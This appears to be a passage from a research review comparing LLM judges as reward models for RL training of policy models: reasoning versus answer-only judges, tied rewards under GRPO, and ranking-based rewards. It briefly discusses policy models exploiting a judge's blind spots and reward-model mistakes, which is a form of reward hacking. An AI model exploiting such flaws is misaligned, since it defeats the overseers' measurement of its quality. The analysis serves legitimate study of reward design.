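In both studies, the judges that did best worked in the same way as the reference evaluator, although this pattern is inferred from comparing the papers and neither reports it. Answer-only judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the reference evaluator answered without reasons. In Liu and colleagues' study, the reference evaluator reasoned at length, and the best judges were those that had copied its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by GRPO without distillation did comparatively badly in both studies.

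If this is the explanation, the studies do not really test whether judges should reason. A judge that reaches its scores the way the reference evaluator does will probably share more of the evaluator's blind spots, and the policy model can exploit those without losing points from the evaluator. A judge with different blind spots leads the policy model towards responses that the evaluator scores lower, even if that judge agrees with the evaluator just as often on a fixed test set.

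Several details fit this explanation. An answer-only judge that received gpt-oss-120b's criteria through rubrics, but not its reasoning, failed. The short-reasoning judges, which had copied gpt-oss-120b at a lower effort setting than the one used for evaluation, did worse. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that their reference evaluator and answer-only judges may have shared preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models.

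Other details don't fit so well. Among untrained judges in the story experiment, the reasoning judge produced the better policy model, with a peak rating of 542 against 476, although the reference evaluator didn't reason. The 235-billion-parameter judge also answered without reasons but showed no clear preference for the answer-only side. So sharing an output format can't be sufficient, and learning from the same evaluator's labels or reasoning may be what matters.

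Another possible explanation is the length of training. Raychev and colleagues' main runs used about 177,000 policy responses each, while Liu and colleagues' longest runs used at least 1.2 million. Liu and colleagues' answer-only judges also looked useful early on. Perhaps the answer-only judges in the story experiment would have failed with more training.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training two reference evaluators on the same human labels, one that reasons and one that doesn't, and using each to train and test both types of judge. People would also have to rate the final responses, because otherwise the experiment would still compare the judges only by a model's ratings.

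A smaller test by Chen and colleagues was closer to neutral because its final scores came from public chat benchmarks instead of the evaluator that had labelled the judges' training data. They used several reward models to choose preferred responses for offline DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The starting model averaged 40.3 over three scores from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. DPO raised this average to 47.1 with a Skywork classifier, 46.9 with the 4-billion-parameter STEP-GRM judge and 48.8 with the 8-billion-parameter one, but lowered it to 37.7 with a judge that was only prompted.

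The best judge therefore leads the classifier by 1.7 points, apparently based on one run of each. Offline DPO also uses a fixed set of responses, so the policy model has little opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes. In this setting, a good classifier gave most of the benefit with much less compute.

### Tied scores

A judge can also give weak rewards because it assigns the same score to different responses. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with prompted judges without special training. The researchers trained small policy models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge marks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

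Such rewards are coarse. Four equally weighted criteria allow only five reward values, so a group of eight responses must contain ties. In the default set-up, 26% to 38% of response pairs within a group had equal rewards.

In one of the paper's examples, six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. GRPO would give each of the six an advantage of +0.47, the 0.6 response −0.28 and the 0 response −2.56. The update can't favour any of the six over the others, even if one is much better, and it mainly discourages the lowest-scoring response.

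Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings. It also produced better policy models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight in which the more capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B, supplied the rewards. The policy models' gains were small, at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 with that judge. GPT-OSS-20B's measured accuracy fell in all four of its settings, though the accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable because the measure for ratings gives partial credit.

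Judging every criterion in one call saves compute but tends to increase ties. In the worst case, with a 3-billion-parameter judge and science questions, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%. A third of all groups had eight identical rewards and so gave the policy model no training signal. The policy model's score on held-out questions from the same dataset fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

However, more ties don't always lead to lower test scores. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts on medical questions without critiques, the share of tied pairs for one policy model rose from 34.8% to 69.4%. The policy model's test scores hardly changed, going from 0.321 to 0.323 on one set and from 0.261 to 0.262 on the other. The comparison is imperfect because the tie rates come from a single run, while the test scores are averages over several. Still, the tie rate alone evidently doesn't predict how well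 a reward will work.

Policy models did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict before its critique, though the differences were again small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can mislead its verdict. Answer-only judges had a similar advantage in the story experiment. But a critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so it is unclear why this order also beat giving no critique.

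### Rewards from rankings

One way to break ties is to use the judge's probabilities. Liu and colleagues did this with their pointwise judges by averaging the possible scores, weighted by how likely the judge was to give each. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4.

This works less well for a judge that reasons first, because by the time it reaches the verdict it often gives one option nearly all the probability. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, propose using a pairwise judge's choices to rank the responses instead. RRC stands for ranking-based reward construction, and it has two versions:

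- **Comparison within the group.** The judge compares the sampled responses with one another, and each response's reward is its number of wins multiplied by 0.1.
- **Comparison with anchors.** The judge compares each sampled response with a fixed set of responses from a reference model. The reward is again the number of wins multiplied by 0.1.

Suppose the policy model writes four answers about the French Revolution, and the judge ranks them consistently. The answers win three, two, one and no comparisons, so their rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and every answer gets a different update.

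If the judge's choices are circular, the method reverses the preferences with the least support until a consistent ranking remains. The team can also ask the judge about each pair eight times and take the majority verdict.

They trained a classifier and a judge from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3, then used each to train a policy model of the same size. Each policy model reasoned before answering, but its reward model received only the final answer. WildBench in the table is a chat benchmark, like AlpacaEval.

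| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT only) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Classifier's score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Judge's probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

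When its probability served as the reward, the judge was hardly better than the classifier, ahead on one of these benchmarks and behind on two. Using rankings as the reward instead improved all three scores, even without repeated votes. The team found similar gains with a smaller judge and with a Qwen2.5 policy model, so they are unlikely to be the result of a lucky run.

The comparison leaves some doubt about how much of the benefit comes from using a judge. The judge learned from human explanations as well as labels, while the classifier learned only from labels. The main results also don't include a classifier whose scores were converted to ranks. Adding one would take almost no extra work, because sorting eight scores requires no further comparisons.

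Rankings also discard how much better one response is than another. Wang and colleagues argue that the number of wins reflects this, but if the judge ranks a group consistently, the wins are always evenly spaced. Eight nearly identical answers then get the same set of advantages as eight very different ones, so small and possibly mistaken preferences have a large effect on training.

Anchors can better show how much two responses differ, because a much better response may beat several anchors that the other loses to. But once all the policy model's responses beat every anchor, they tie again.

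Anchors don't save compute in the main experiment either, although the paper presents them as needing less. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, while comparing every pair of responses takes 28. Anchors require fewer judgments only when there are few of them relative to the number of responses. With eight votes per comparison, the best result in the table required 512 judgments per prompt. A classifier would score the eight responses in eight passes without generating any text.

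Ranking does not correct the judge's mistakes either. In their pairwise experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded each response by the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group. After GRPO standardises the rewards, this gives the same advantages as counting wins. The policy model trained with the answer-only judge still got worse, as judged by gpt-oss-120b.
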